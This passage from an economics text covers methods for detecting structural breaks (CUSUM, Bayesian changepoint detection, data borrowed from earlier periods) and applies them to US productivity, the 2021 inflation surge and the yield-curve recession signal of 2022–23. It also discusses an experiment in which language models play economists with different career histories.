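| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
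| 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

The rise begins in year six. With a threshold of 1, the alarm sounds in year four, before the rise. With a threshold of 3, it sounds in year eight, with 6 in year nine, and with 8 not at all during the decade. A higher threshold always means fewer false alarms and a longer wait to detect a real change.

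A CUSUM is slow to detect a shift in US productivity growth at any sensible threshold. One example is a rise in average growth from 1.4% to 2.7%, with Kahn and Rich's standard deviation of 3.9 points and each quarter's deviation treated as independent. By a standard approximation, a CUSUM that gives a false alarm once every 25 years on average will take nearly six years to detect the rise. If the forecaster will accept only one false alarm a century, the average delay is more than ten years. Growth may have become steadier since the 1980s, but even with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the delay would be about three and a half years at one false alarm every 25 years.

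Page's method assumes the old average is known. In economics it has to be estimated, and any error in the estimate also accumulates in the running total. Chu and colleagues therefore estimate the model on a historical period without a break, then monitor new data with one of two procedures. The CUSUM procedure adds up the new forecast errors, while the fluctuation procedure re-estimates the model as data arrive and checks how far the estimates have moved. Both use an alarm boundary that widens over time, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm near a chosen level such as 5%. How soon they detect a real break depends on its size, its timing and the noise in the data.

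*Monitoring structural change in dynamic econometric models* (Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues, 2002) extended these procedures and applied them to US labour productivity. One run in the strucchange example monitors the manufacturing series from January 1980, with 1964–1979 as the historical period. The alarm comes in August 1998 with a boundary that widens in a straight line, and in May 2000 with the program's standard boundary. These alarms are about four and six years late if the break occurred in 1994, the middle of Hansen's range, and about seven and nine years late if it occurred in April 1991, as the two-break fit suggests.

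Forecasters can shorten the delay by looking at other data that ought to change at the same time. In the standard theory of economic growth, output, consumption and pay, each measured per hour worked, rise at the same rate in the long run. Kahn and Rich used all three to estimate the probability that the economy was in a high-growth or a low-growth regime, and treated the business cycle separately. Productivity data alone could not establish that growth had risen in the mid-1990s. With the other series, the probability of a switch became fairly high only once the data ran to the end of 1999. Kahn and Rich calculate that their method would have detected the switch within two years of the date that later data suggest. But measured growth rose at the start of 1996, about four years before the method would have detected the switch.

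### The probability of a recent break

A forecaster usually wants the probability that the old regime has ended, which an on-or-off alarm doesn't give. Ryan Adams and David MacKay's *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) provides a method for estimating it. The method tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last break, by assigning a probability to every possible value.

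In a slightly simplified version, the forecaster first chooses H, the chance of a break before each new observation. When observation x arrives, each possible run length r either grows by one or gives way to a new run:

P(r + 1) ∝ P(r) × (1 − H) × p(x given the last r observations)

P(new run) ∝ H × p(x given no earlier observations).

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. A long run gains probability when its past data predict the new observation well and loses probability to a new run when they predict it badly.

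Suppose that before year six of the example, a long record shows average growth of 1% with a standard deviation of one point. Each year has a 2% chance of a break, and after a break the new average follows a bell curve around 1% with a standard deviation of two points. After growth of 3% in year six, the probability that the old run has ended rises to only 4%. It rises to 6% after growth of 2% in year seven, to 95% after growth of 5% in year eight, and to 99% after year nine. By the end of year eight, the method gives a 55% chance that the new run began in year six, although the probability of a break was only 4% at the end of year six.

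The jump in year eight depends heavily on the assumption of a bell curve. Growth of 5% is four standard deviations above the old average, which has a one-in-30,000 chance under a bell curve. Such outliers are more common in real economic data, for example when a recession ends, so a forecaster who assumes a bell curve will mistake some of them for breaks. Later observations partly correct this. If growth had been 1% in year nine, the probability of a break would have fallen from 95% to about 70%. The forecaster also has to choose H, and a higher value makes the method detect breaks sooner but raises the risk of false alarms.

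A forecaster who averages the old and new forecasts can use the resulting probability as π, the chance that the old pattern has broken. The method produces a forecast for each possible run length, so it can also supply the new forecast. None of this protects against a break that comes after the forecast, as happened with inflation in 2021.

### Forecasting with little data from the new regime

M. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that the best sample for forecasting after a break often includes some data from before it. A new regime starts with few observations, and an average of a few noisy numbers may be further from the truth than an average that includes some older ones. The older data add some bias to the forecast but make it less variable.

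The arithmetic is simple when only the average changes. If growth has changed by δ, its standard deviation is σ, and the forecaster averages v observations from after the break with w from before it, the expected squared error of that average is

σ²/(v + w) + (w·δ/(v + w))².

The first term is noise and the second is bias. With a rise of 1.3 points, a standard deviation of 3.9 and 12 quarters of new data, the typical error (the square root of this expression) is 1.13 points if the forecaster uses only the new data. Adding the last seven quarters before the break reduces it to 1.01, while adding the last 100 raises it to 1.22. With only four quarters of new data, the error is 1.95 points using the new data alone and 1.31 with 100 old quarters included. A forecaster with one year of new data would do better to keep the old data, even knowing that a break had occurred.

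This calculation assumes that the date and size of the break are known, and having to estimate them removes much of the advantage. In his lectures, Hansen reads Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations as showing that the simpler method of using only the data after the estimated break date works about as well. He says that there is "no good theory" of forecasting after breaks, and advises economists to add their own judgement to the statistical results.

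Michael Clements and David Hendry studied a remedy called intercept correction, which doesn't require refitting the model. If recent forecasts have all been too low, the forecaster adds their average error to the next forecast. Suppose a model keeps forecasting 1.4% growth, and the last four results were 1.0, 1.6, 0.8 and 1.4 percentage points higher. The average error is 1.2 points, so the corrected forecast is 2.6%. This works even if nobody knows why the level has shifted.

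The correction also adds some of the recent noise to the forecast. If there has been no break, correcting by the latest error alone doubles the variance of the next forecast error, while correcting by the average of the last four errors raises it by 25%. With a rise of 1.3 points and a standard deviation of 3.9, the correction reduces the expected squared error only if it averages errors from more than nine quarters. For a less noisy series or a larger break, one or two errors might be enough.

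### Has US productivity growth risen again?

Output per hour has grown faster since late 2022, and many economists wonder whether artificial intelligence has started another period of fast growth like the late 1990s. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, estimates that productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). He believes businesses are starting to benefit from their earlier investment in AI, but he cautions that confirming a new trend will take several more periods of sustained growth.

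Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, found that two well-known productivity measures did not yet provide strong evidence of a shift. They add that the early part of the 1990s surge produced similarly mixed signals. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) expresses more confidence that a revival has appeared. It estimates trend growth in non-farm businesses at 2.5% in the first quarter of 2026, the strongest since the revival of 1997–2005.

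A break test on so few observations could hardly show whether trend growth has changed. If trend growth were still 1.4% and quarterly growth had a standard deviation of 3.9 points around it, annual growth would reach 2.7% or more by chance in about one year in four. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, it would do so in about one year in seven.

Even 13 quarters of faster growth would be too few to establish a break. If growth had averaged 2.7% from the start of 2023 to early 2026, the difference from 1.4% would be 1.2 standard errors with the larger standard deviation and 1.9 with the smaller one. Someone who had named the start of 2023 in advance would need about 2.0 standard errors, and someone who found the date by searching would need 2.9, the square root of Andrews's 8.68. With the smaller standard deviation, a rise of 1.3 points would have to last about eight years before the typical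 result reached 2.9.

In a long series, Andrews's search would not test the date, because it leaves out the last 15% of the sample. In quarterly data from 1947 to 2026, that excludes every break after about 2014. He later designed a test for the end of a sample, which compares the model's errors over, for example, the last 12 quarters with its errors over every earlier stretch of 12. This is closer to what forecasters want to know now, but the test would often miss a difference of 1.3 points, because growth ordinarily varies so much between three-year periods. If a test run in 2026 finds no break, that is therefore only weak evidence that there has been none.

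Other evidence may help sooner, as it did in the 1990s. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) broke the recent growth down by industry and found that a small set of industries accounts for most of the gains. Industries that use AI more have tended to see faster productivity growth, but AI use explains little of the change in each industry's contribution to total growth. That makes it harder to argue that AI has already moved the whole economy into a new regime, though it could still do so as more firms adopt it. Consumption and pay per hour are also worth watching, since Kahn and Rich needed them to identify the earlier speed-up.

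A real rise might also be temporary. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016) notes that barely a decade earlier, economists were debating whether information technology had raised growth permanently. By 2016, much of the research was about a possible slowdown.

In the meantime, a forecaster can give the faster trend some weight. Suppose that before seeing the 2025 figure, they thought there was a 20% chance that trend growth had risen from 1.4% to 2.7%. A year of 2.7% growth should raise that to about 24% with the larger standard deviation, or 30% with the smaller one. Their forecast for trend growth would then be 1.7% or 1.8%. Starting at 50% would give a forecast between 2.1% and 2.3%, so for now the forecast depends more on the starting probability than on the new data.

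## The 2021 inflation surge: a break that forecasters missed

US consumer prices rose by about 7% in 2021. By Beck's count, annual inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous 30 years. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) compares the 2021 outcome with the main published forecasts. Its inflation figure for 2021 is 6.93%, the average of the twelve monthly rises in the consumer price index, each converted to an annual rate.

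| Source | First figure given in 2021 (%) | Average of its 2021 figures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cleveland Fed's daily estimate of current inflation | 1.5 | 4.49 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 2.5 | 3.89 |
| Federal Reserve policymakers | 2.4 | 3.83 |
| Blue Chip panel of business economists | 2.0 | 3.37 |
| Firms in the Atlanta Fed's survey | 2.2 | 2.82 |
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.9 | 2.65 |

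These sources did not all forecast the same thing. The policymakers used a different price index, for example, and the firms forecast their own unit costs.

The averages also understate the forecasters' errors, because they include figures from late in the year, when the surge was obvious. The budget office's 2.65% is the midpoint between its February forecast of 1.9% and its July forecast of 3.4%. The professional forecasters' 3.89% seems to average four forecasts, each for a quarter already in progress. For 2021 as a whole, the panel's median forecast in February was 2.2%, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2021 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2021). The error in that forecast was nearly five percentage points, compared with the three implied by the panel's average.

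The table below shows what went wrong by comparing the panel's forecasts for the following quarter with the outcomes. The forecasts come from the February survey and the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2021* and *Third Quarter 2021* surveys. The outcomes are approximate and calculated from Stevanović's monthly data.

| Survey | Forecast for the current quarter (%) | Forecast for the next quarter (%) | Outcome in the next quarter (%) |
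|---|---|---|---|
| February | 2.5 | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| May | 3.2 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| August | 5.2 | 2.6 | 9.0 |

By August the forecasters knew that inflation was high, but they expected it to halve within a quarter. The Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) reports that they raised their forecast for early 2022 to 5.5%, from 3.0% in the *Fourth Quarter 2021* survey three months earlier. Their forecast for average inflation over ten years rose only slightly, from 2.20% in February 2021 to 2.55% in November. They correctly expected the surge to end but badly underestimated how long it would last.

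### Why tests on earlier data could not find the break

In December 2020, a forecaster had decades of monthly inflation figures, all from before the regime changed. A break test compares one part of a record with another, so it can't detect a change that hasn't yet affected the data.

Stevanović's basic model is close to the one Hansen used for manufacturing productivity, with an extra term for the previous month's error:

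y_t = α + ρ·y_{t−1} + e_t + θ·e_{t−1}.

Here y_t is inflation in month t. Using data from 1960 to 2020, he estimates α at 0.49 and ρ at 0.86. The model's long-run average is therefore 0.49/(1 − 0.86), or 3.5%, and its forecasts stay close to that figure throughout 2021. The data include the high inflation of the 1970s, but the many years of lower inflation outweigh it.

More flexible models did worse. One allowed for a low-inflation and a high-inflation regime, and forecast 3.29%. Its data included the 1970s, but recent figures looked so much like the low regime that it assigned the high one almost no probability. Another let its parameters drift from January 2020, in case the pandemic had changed them. It adjusted to the falling prices of early 2020, which moved its forecast in the wrong direction, to 1.73%. Forecasts from five machine-learning models with access to about 128 economic series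 averaged 3.00%.

New data improved the forecasts only slowly. When Stevanović re-estimated the basic model each month, its forecasts never went much above 5%, even in September. The machine-learning models began to react in May, but they still predicted a quick return to normal.

A monitoring rule such as Page's CUSUM would have raised an alarm before the end of the summer. Suppose the old average is 2%, monthly figures have a standard deviation of three points, and the forecaster wants to detect a rise of four points. Subtracting 4 from each month's figure gives running totals of 0 in January, 0.1 in February, 2.4 in March, 5.8 in April and 9.8 in May. With a threshold of 9, which would produce a false alarm about once every 24 years if months were independent, the alarm comes with the May figure, published in June. But the alarm shows only that inflation has risen, not whether it will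 stay high, which is what the professional forecasters got wrong in August.

### Borrowing data from the 1970s

Stevanović's remedy is to use data from an earlier period that resembles the one being forecast. He chose the 1970s, when oil shocks pushed up prices while monetary policy was loose, and tried three ways of using data from that decade. All the forecasts start from December 2020.

One is intercept correction, using errors from four decades earlier instead of recent ones. He fitted the model to data up to January 1978, forecast the next twelve months, and recorded how far each forecast fell short. He then added those errors to the twelve forecasts for 2021. For March, the basic forecast was 3.47% and the matching error from 1978 was 5.08 points, so the corrected forecast was 8.55%. A more cautious version averages the errors from 96 starting months between 1973 and 1980.

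He also re-estimated the whole model using only data from 1973–1980. This raised α to 0.83 and ρ to 0.90, so inflation in the model was more persistent and tended towards a much higher average. The resulting forecast was 4.4% for January 2021, rising to 7.5% by December.

The last method keeps every month since 1960 but gives more weight to months when oil prices were changing at about the same rate as in December 2020. The weight of month t is proportional to

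exp(−u²/2), where u = (z_t − z_T)/b.

z_t is the annualized growth of the oil price in month t, z_T is its growth in December 2020, and b controls how quickly the weight falls as the two diverge. Stevanović's procedure set b at about 23 points. A month whose oil-price growth differed by 23 points gets 61% of the weight of a perfect match, and one that differed by 69 points gets about 1%. The result rests on the equivalent of only 33 months of data.

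The last column below, calculated from his monthly forecasts, gives the average size of the error in a single month.

| Method | Average forecast for 2021 (%) | Average monthly error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 3.52 | 3.5 |
| Correction with errors from 1978–79 | 6.83 | 2.8 |
| Correction with average errors from 1973–80 | 5.00 | 2.6 |
| Model re-estimated on 1973–80 | 6.19 | 2.1 |
| Months weighted by oil-price growth | 7.82 | 1.9 |
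| Outcome | 6.93 | |

All four versions improved on the basic model. The correction that came within 0.1 points of the annual average had the largest monthly errors of the four. It was almost five points too high in August and nearly seven too low in October, so its accuracy on the annual average was partly luck. Stevanović argues that the annual average matters more, because policymakers needed to know whether 2021 would be a high-inflation year.

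The results also depend on choices a forecaster would have had to make before knowing the outcome. Taking the errors from a starting month in 1974 or 1975 produces forecasts below zero, because a recession was bringing inflation down. Re-estimating the model gives steadier results, with 34 of the 56 periods that Stevanović tried producing forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%. But two programs fitting the same model to 1973–1980 gave 6.19% and 7.69%. Weighting by oil prices failed for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy. The forecast was 2.2%, about the same as the basic model's, but the outcome was 5.3%.

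Stevanović also tested the methods on 1979, using data up to December 1978 and the first oil shock as the precedent. Inflation averaged 12.45% that year, and the basic model forecast 8.00%. Correcting the forecast with the errors of 1973 gave 12.92%, while re-estimating the model on 1973–1975 gave 9.08%. Weighting by oil prices gave 7.71%, slightly worse than no adjustment, because oil prices were not yet rising quickly. The 1979 test is useful evidence from a separate episode, but inflation surged in both test years, so we can't tell from these tests how often the methods would predict a surge that never came.

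### Would a forecaster have chosen the 1970s?

According to Stevanović, the resemblance was visible by December 2020. Oil prices were recovering quickly, governments and central banks were stimulating the economy, and the New York Fed's Global Supply Chain Pressure Index was 4.0 standard deviations above its average.

Nobody could have consulted that index at the time, because it first appeared in January 2022 (New York Fed, 2022). The figure of 4.0 is also hard to reconcile with the index's history. Liberty Street Economics (2022), the New York Fed's research blog, describes a dip in summer 2020 and a dramatic rise that began that winter. A later post, *Global Supply Chain Pressure Index* (2023), puts the peak at 4.3 at the end of 2021.

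Forecasters had other evidence of supply problems. Australian Manufacturing's *Global manufacturing PMI* reported that a global survey of manufacturers for December 2020 found unprecedented delays and rising prices. It was harder to conclude from this that the 1970s were the right precedent. Forecasters could equally have chosen the Korean War, when inflation jumped and soon fell back, or the years after 2008, when heavy stimulus did not lead to high inflation. Stevanović rejects both because neither combined a supply shock with lasting inflation, but forecasters in 2021 disagreed about whether inflation would last.

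His own account shows how hard it was to make this choice early. He had lived through hyperinflation in Yugoslavia and had recently used a historical analogy to forecast the Covid recession, yet he did not apply the 1970s analogy to inflation until May 2021, when prices were already accelerating. His forecasts were far above any others available, but the December 2020 forecasts in his paper are reconstructions he made in 2026. He says he chose the 1978–79 errors because that period resembled early 2021, which a forecaster in December 2020 had not yet seen.

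The analogy may also have worked partly for the wrong reason. Stevanović cites research by Domenico Giannone and Giorgio Primiceri that found demand, not supply, was the main cause of the surge. He replies that this makes a forecast based on supply shocks conservative. The finding also means a good forecast for 2021 is only limited evidence that the 1970s were the right comparison.

### What the same analogy would have predicted after 2008

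The re-estimated model predicts high inflation from almost any starting point. With α at 0.83 and ρ at 0.90, its long-run average is 0.83/(1 − 0.90), or 8.3%. If inflation is 2% and the last month brought no surprise, the forecast h months ahead is

8.3 − 6.3 × 0.9^h.

That gives an average of 4.9% over the next year and 6.5% by the twelfth month. A forecaster who used this method at the end of 2010 would have predicted inflation that was much too high, since prices rose by about 3% in 2011 and by less than 2% in each of the next three years. Intercept correction with the 1978–79 errors would have added an average of 3.3 points to a forecast made in any year.

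Stevanović would not have used the analogy for the financial crisis itself, which he describes as a collapse in demand. But 2011 is a harder case, because monetary policy was very loose and Liberty Street Economics records a substantial rise in supply-chain pressure after the earthquake in Japan and floods in Thailand. That rise was small compared with the one after 2020, so a strict enough threshold would separate the two, but a forecaster would have had to set it before seeing the larger shock.

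Averaging the ordinary forecast with the one based on the 1970s analogy would have been safer than choosing between them. Suppose a forecaster in early 2021 saw a 25% chance that the economy was entering a period like the 1970s. Weighting the panel's 2.2% and the re-estimated model's 6.2% accordingly gives 0.75 × 2.2% + 0.25 × 6.2% = 3.2%. This is still far too low for 2021, but it would have signalled the risk, and using the same weight in 2011 would have done little harm.

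### People who remembered high inflation

People old enough to remember the inflation of the 1970s expected more inflation in 2021 than younger people did. In the New York Fed's regular survey of households that February, median expected inflation over the next year was 4.0% among people over 60 and 3.0% among those under 40. By the middle of the year, the older group expected nearly 6%, while the younger group stayed below 5%.

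Before the pandemic, older people already expected inflation to be about half a percentage point higher than younger people did, and for years this did not make their forecasts any better. But by February 2021, before the first large monthly rise in prices, the gap had doubled. It peaked at nearly two points in the middle of that year and had almost disappeared by 2024. The gap may be an early warning, but to know how far to trust it, a forecaster would need to know how often it had widened without a surge following.

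Stevanović explains the gap with a model by Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel, in which people learn about inflation mainly from what they have lived through. They give each new observation a weight of θ divided by the number of periods they have experienced. If θ is 3 and the periods are years, someone with 20 years of experience gives a new year a weight of 15%, and someone with 60 gives it 5%. So younger people's estimates change faster, while older people's estimates still include the 1970s.

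The gap between young and old people's forecasts widened in early 2021, although faster learning by the young should have narrowed it after a surprise. The model can also explain the widening, because people who remember the 1970s see inflation as more persistent, so a high reading raises their forecast for the coming year by more. But since one effect narrows the gap and the other widens it, it is hard to say what pattern would count against the theory. The survey comparison also doesn't adjust for differences in what age groups buy and where they get their news.

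### Language models as experienced and young economists

To isolate the effect of experience, Stevanović asked two language models, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o, to forecast inflation in 2021 while playing different economists. The experienced economist had worked since the early 1970s and remembered the oil embargo and the high inflation that followed. The young economist had started in the mid-2000s, and a neutral one had no career history. Stevanović instructed all three to use no knowledge of later events and gave them the same economic data, as of January, April, July or October 2021. Running each combination of economist and date five times on each model produced 120 sets of monthly forecasts.

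With the January data, the experienced economist forecast average inflation of 3.87% and the young one 2.42%. With the April data, the figures were 5.33% and 3.63%. The neutral version fell between them every time. The choice of precedent also affected which evidence seemed relevant. The experienced economist treated 25% growth in the money supply as a strong sign of inflation, while the young one dismissed it because money growth had not predicted inflation after 2008.

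By October the gap had narrowed to 0.38 points, mostly because nine of the twelve months were already known and identical for both economists. Over the remaining three months, the experienced economist's forecasts averaged 5.5% and the young one's 4.0%. That gap of about 1.5 points is roughly the same as the full-year gap in January, although Stevanović takes the narrowing as a sign that the young economist was learning from the new data.

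Both models had also trained on text that described what happened in 2021, and telling a model to forget the outcome doesn't remove that knowledge. Stevanović therefore looks only at the difference between the two economists' forecasts, because hindsight cancels out if it raises both by the same amount. For example, if the forecasts would be 3.4% and 1.9% without hindsight, and hindsight adds half a point to each, the gap remains 1.5 points.

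That assumption may be wrong. The experienced economist's instructions mention the oil embargo and stagflation, which appear in many later articles about 2021, so they could lead the model to recall more of what happened. Stevanović acknowledges this risk but replies that the gap narrowed over the year and that the neutral forecasts stayed in the middle. The first point is weak for the reason above, and the second would also hold if each set of instructions pushed the forecast in a different direction.

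The instructions did push the young economist strongly toward a low forecast, by stating that their "baseline view of inflation is anchored" to the past two decades. The experiment therefore shows that a model's forecast can depend heavily on the precedent in its instructions. It is much weaker evidence on whether experience changes real economists' forecasts. A cleaner test would give the models only a career history and ask about events after their training data ended.

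### Did disagreement give a warning?

When forecasters start to disagree, some of them may have noticed a change that others have missed. A common measure of this disagreement is the interquartile range, the width of the band containing the middle half of the forecasts. Stevanović reports this range for the professional forecasters in each 2021 survey.

| Survey | Interquartile range (points) | Latest monthly inflation known at about that time (%) |
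|---|---|---|
| February | 1.39 | 2.9 (January) |
| May | 1.54 | 7.5 (April) |
| August | 2.27 | 5.5 (July) |
| November | 1.25 | 11.5 (October) |

Disagreement among the forecasters lagged inflation. It had hardly risen by May, although prices had jumped in March, and it peaked in August after four months of inflation above 6%. By November the forecasters disagreed less than they had in February, but their forecast for the next quarter was still far too low.

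The Blue Chip panel's figures show a similar delay. The gap between the average of its ten highest forecasts and the average of its ten lowest stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 points until May. It jumped to 1.5 in June and fell to 0.2 by December. Much of that fall was inevitable, because the panel was forecasting inflation for the calendar year and most of the year's figures were already known.

Household surveys may contain earlier signs, because households disagree far more than professionals. The economist Ricardo Reis has studied the spread and skew of their expectations as well as the average. Suppose seven households in ten expect 2% inflation and three expect 3%. If those three raise their forecasts to 8%, the median stays at 2%, but the average rises from 2.3% to 3.8% and the answers become skewed upwards. A forecaster who follows only the median would miss the change. According to Stevanović,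 Reis (2026) also found that a model including household expectations predicted inflation from 2021 to 2024 well. That model received new data each period, so its task was easier than forecasting all of 2021 from December 2020.

### What disagreement leaves out

Even perfect agreement says little about shocks that nobody expects. In *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, Lahiri and Sheng (2010) split each forecaster's error into a part that is personal and a part that everyone shares. Their result is

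uncertainty = disagreement + expected variance of shared shocks,

where uncertainty is the average variance of the forecasters' errors and disagreement is the variance of their forecasts.

Suppose five forecasters predict inflation of 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6%. Their forecasts have a variance of 0.08, or a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. If shared shocks have a standard deviation of one point, total uncertainty is the sum of the two variances, 0.08 + 1 = 1.08, and a typical error is about one point. If the standard deviation of shared shocks doubles to two points, total uncertainty rises to 4.08 and the typical error to about two points, even if the five forecasts, and so the disagreement among them, stay the same.

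If inflation is then 7%, all five forecasts are too low by between 4.4 and 5.2 points. The forecasters share nearly all of that error, as forecasters did in 2021, and the spread of their forecasts did not indicate its size.

In a stable period, the variance of shared shocks changes little, so disagreement among forecasters can rise and fall with uncertainty fairly closely. Lahiri and Sheng conclude that the reliability of disagreement as a measure of uncertainty depends on how stable conditions are and how far ahead people are forecasting. The horizon matters because more shared shocks can arrive over a longer period. Disagreement is therefore least reliable in unstable periods, when forecasters most want to know whether conditions have changed.

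European data support this caution. Glas (2020), in *Five dimensions of the uncertainty–disagreement linkage*, found that disagreement among forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey from 1999 to 2018 was generally a poor substitute for their own stated uncertainty. The strength of the link varied with the measure of spread, the variable and the forecast horizon. The link was also weaker within the periods before and after the Great Recession began than over the whole period, so part of the overall link may reflect a single shift in both measures at about the same time.

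A rise in disagreement is still worth investigating, but a forecaster should not set the width of an interval by the spread of opinions alone. The average forecast's past errors are a better guide to shared shocks, because averaging removes many personal differences. Those errors need to include some turbulent years. Stevanović's basic model was 4.45 points too low for 1979, close to the professional panel's error in February 2021, and a record that began in 1991 would have contained no such error.

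## The US recession forecast for 2023: a rule with few past cases

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% in 2023 to bring inflation down. By late 2022, many forecasters expected a recession within a year. Their best-known evidence was the yield curve, which had inverted (short-term rates rose above long-term rates) before all eight US recessions since 1968. It inverted again in 2022, but no recession followed.

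### The yield curve and its record

The yield curve compares the interest rates on government bonds of different lengths. Lending to the US Treasury for ten years usually pays more than lending for three months. When it pays less, the curve is inverted. Analysts usually follow the term spread, which is the ten-year rate minus either the three-month or the two-year rate.

The ten-year rate is roughly the average short-term rate that investors expect over the decade, plus a term premium, the extra return they want for lending for so long. Suppose the short-term rate is 5%, and investors expect it to stay there for a year and then average 3% for nine years. The expected average is 3.2%, and a term premium of half a percentage point brings the ten-year rate to 3.7%, 1.3 points below the short-term rate. Investors often expect rate cuts like these because they foresee a recession, when central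 banks usually lower rates. But they may also expect cuts because high inflation is about to fall, which was plausible in 2022.

Estrella (2005), in *The Yield Curve as a Leading Indicator*, reported that the yield spread had predicted essentially every US recession since 1950, usually four to six quarters ahead. The one false signal came before a slowdown in 1967. He also noted that no theory ties recessions to inversion specifically. Twice in the 1990s the spread fell to within half a percentage point of zero, and the economy kept growing.

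Sources count the spread's record differently. In BNN Bloomberg's *Pioneering yield curve economist sees US able to dodge recession*, Campbell Harvey, whose 1986 dissertation linked the spread to economic growth, put it at "8 for 8" since 1968. A count starting two years earlier would include the false signal that Noahpinion's *Does the yield curve tell us a recession* dates to 1966. The Canadian bank BMO finds only one false signal before the 2023 forecast, in 1998. Federal Reserve (2018) used quarterly averages of the ten-year minus three-month spread and found an inversion before only five of the previous six recessions.

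The ten-year rate fell below the two-year rate briefly in April 2022 and again that July, according to MUFG's *This time is different* (2023). It then stayed below until September 2024. The gap was widest in July 2023, at 1.08 percentage points. MUFG's *Longest 2s10s Yield Curve Inversion Since the 1970s* (2024) called the inversion the longest in 50 years. The ten-year rate was also below the three-month rate from October 2022 to December 2024.

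### The forecasts and the outcome

The New York Fed publishes a simple model that turns the ten-year minus three-month spread into a probability that the economy will be in recession twelve months later:

P = Φ(−0.5333 − 0.6330 × spread).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A spread of zero gives a 30% probability of recession, and the probability reaches 50% only when the spread falls to −0.84 points. So even in this model, an inversion alone did not make a recession likely. In May 2023 the spread was about −1.71 points, which gave 71%, the highest reading since 1982 according to Benzinga's *US Economy Alarmed*. The New York Fed's *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread* states that the parameters come from data for 1959–2009, which cover 612 months but only eight recessions.

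The economist Menzie Chinn fitted a similar model to data from 1986 onwards. Econbrowser's *Plain vanilla term spread model based recession probabilities* (2023) gives a recession probability of 86% for the same month, or 89% without the pandemic. The choice of sample changed the forecast by at least 15 percentage points.

Other models used more indicators. The model in the Conference Board's *US recession probability reaches 96 percent heading into Q4* (September 2022) combined the ten-year minus two-year spread with financial conditions, the Fed's bond holdings and the Board's index of ten leading indicators. That index was already close to signaling a recession on its own, according to the Conference Board's *LEI signals US on cusp of recession* (2022). But Estrella notes that the index has included the yield curve since 1996, so the model counted the curve more than once.

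A month later, a Bloomberg Economics model with 13 indicators put the chance of a recession within a year at 100%. BNN Bloomberg's *Forecast for U.S. recession within year hits 100%* also reports the model's forecasts of 25% within ten months and 73% within eleven. Together, the three forecasts imply a 75% chance that the recession would start in the eleventh or twelfth month. Nobody can date recessions that precisely in advance, so there was good reason to distrust the model before the outcome was known. The 42 economists in Bloomberg's own survey put the chance of a recession at 60%.

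The last column below gives each forecast's Brier score (lower is better), given that no recession came.

| Forecast | Chance of recession | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| BNN Bloomberg: Bloomberg Economics model, October 2022 | 100% | 1.00 |
| The Conference Board, September 2022 | 96% | 0.92 |
| Econbrowser, May 2023 data | 86% | 0.74 |
| New York Fed, May 2023 | 71% | 0.50 |
| BNN Bloomberg: survey of economists, October 2022 | 60% | 0.36 |
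| Post-war base rate | 16% | 0.03 |

From 1945 to 2020, the average time from the start of one recession to the start of the next was 75 months (NBER), which gives a base rate of about one year in six in which a recession began. One outcome can't show that this base rate was the best forecast. A forecaster who says 71% should expect to be wrong 29% of the time, so a miss could be bad luck, but that can't explain a miss after a forecast of 100%.

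The Conference Board repeatedly delayed the start date in its recession forecast. In September 2022 it expected a recession to start before the end of the year. By April 2023 it had moved the start to the middle of that year (The Conference Board's *Economy Watch* (2023)), and by September to early 2024. Each new date looked reasonable on its own, but the repeated revisions obscured the failure of the original forecast.

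NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* lists the latest US recession as running from a peak in activity in February 2020 to a trough in April 2020. The National Bureau of Economic Research committee that dates recessions waits months before declaring one, so it might not yet have listed a recession that began in late 2026, but it would have listed one from 2023 or 2024. There was little sign of a new recession in December 2026. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists expected growth to continue, and that their most common answer for the start of the next recession was 2029 or later.

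### What eight successes in eight cases are worth

People often took the yield curve's perfect record to mean that a recession was nearly certain. By the rule of succession, eight successes in eight cases imply a 90% chance that the next signal will be right. Reaching 99% would take 98 successes in a row, or about 600 years at the post-war rate of recessions. A signal that is right only 69% of the time still has a 5% chance of being right in eight cases out of eight.

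The figure changes with defensible changes to the count.

| Cases counted | Record | Chance next time |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey's count since 1968 | 8 of 8 | 90% |
| Adding the false signal of 1966 | 8 of 9 | 82% |
| Leaving out the 2020 recession | 7 of 7 | 89% |
| Adding 1966 and counting 2020 as a failure | 7 of 9 | 73% |
| Only recessions after Harvey's dissertation | 4 of 4 | 83% |

The 2020 recession is a doubtful success because a pandemic caused it, and bond investors in 2019 could not have known about that. The recessions after 1986 deserve extra weight because they came after the rule was published, but there are only four of them. Earlier successes are weaker evidence because economists have tried many indicators and remember the ones that worked. If they had tried 100 worthless indicators, each with an even chance of being right about each recession, there would be a 32% chance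 that at least one was right about all eight.

Some of the eight cases also share causes. The recessions of 1980 and 1981–82 began 18 months apart, during the same campaign by the Fed against inflation, so the second added little new evidence about how the curve behaves in other conditions. If ρ is the correlation between cases, n cases carry roughly as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.2, eight cases are worth about 3.3, and the rule of succession gives 81%.

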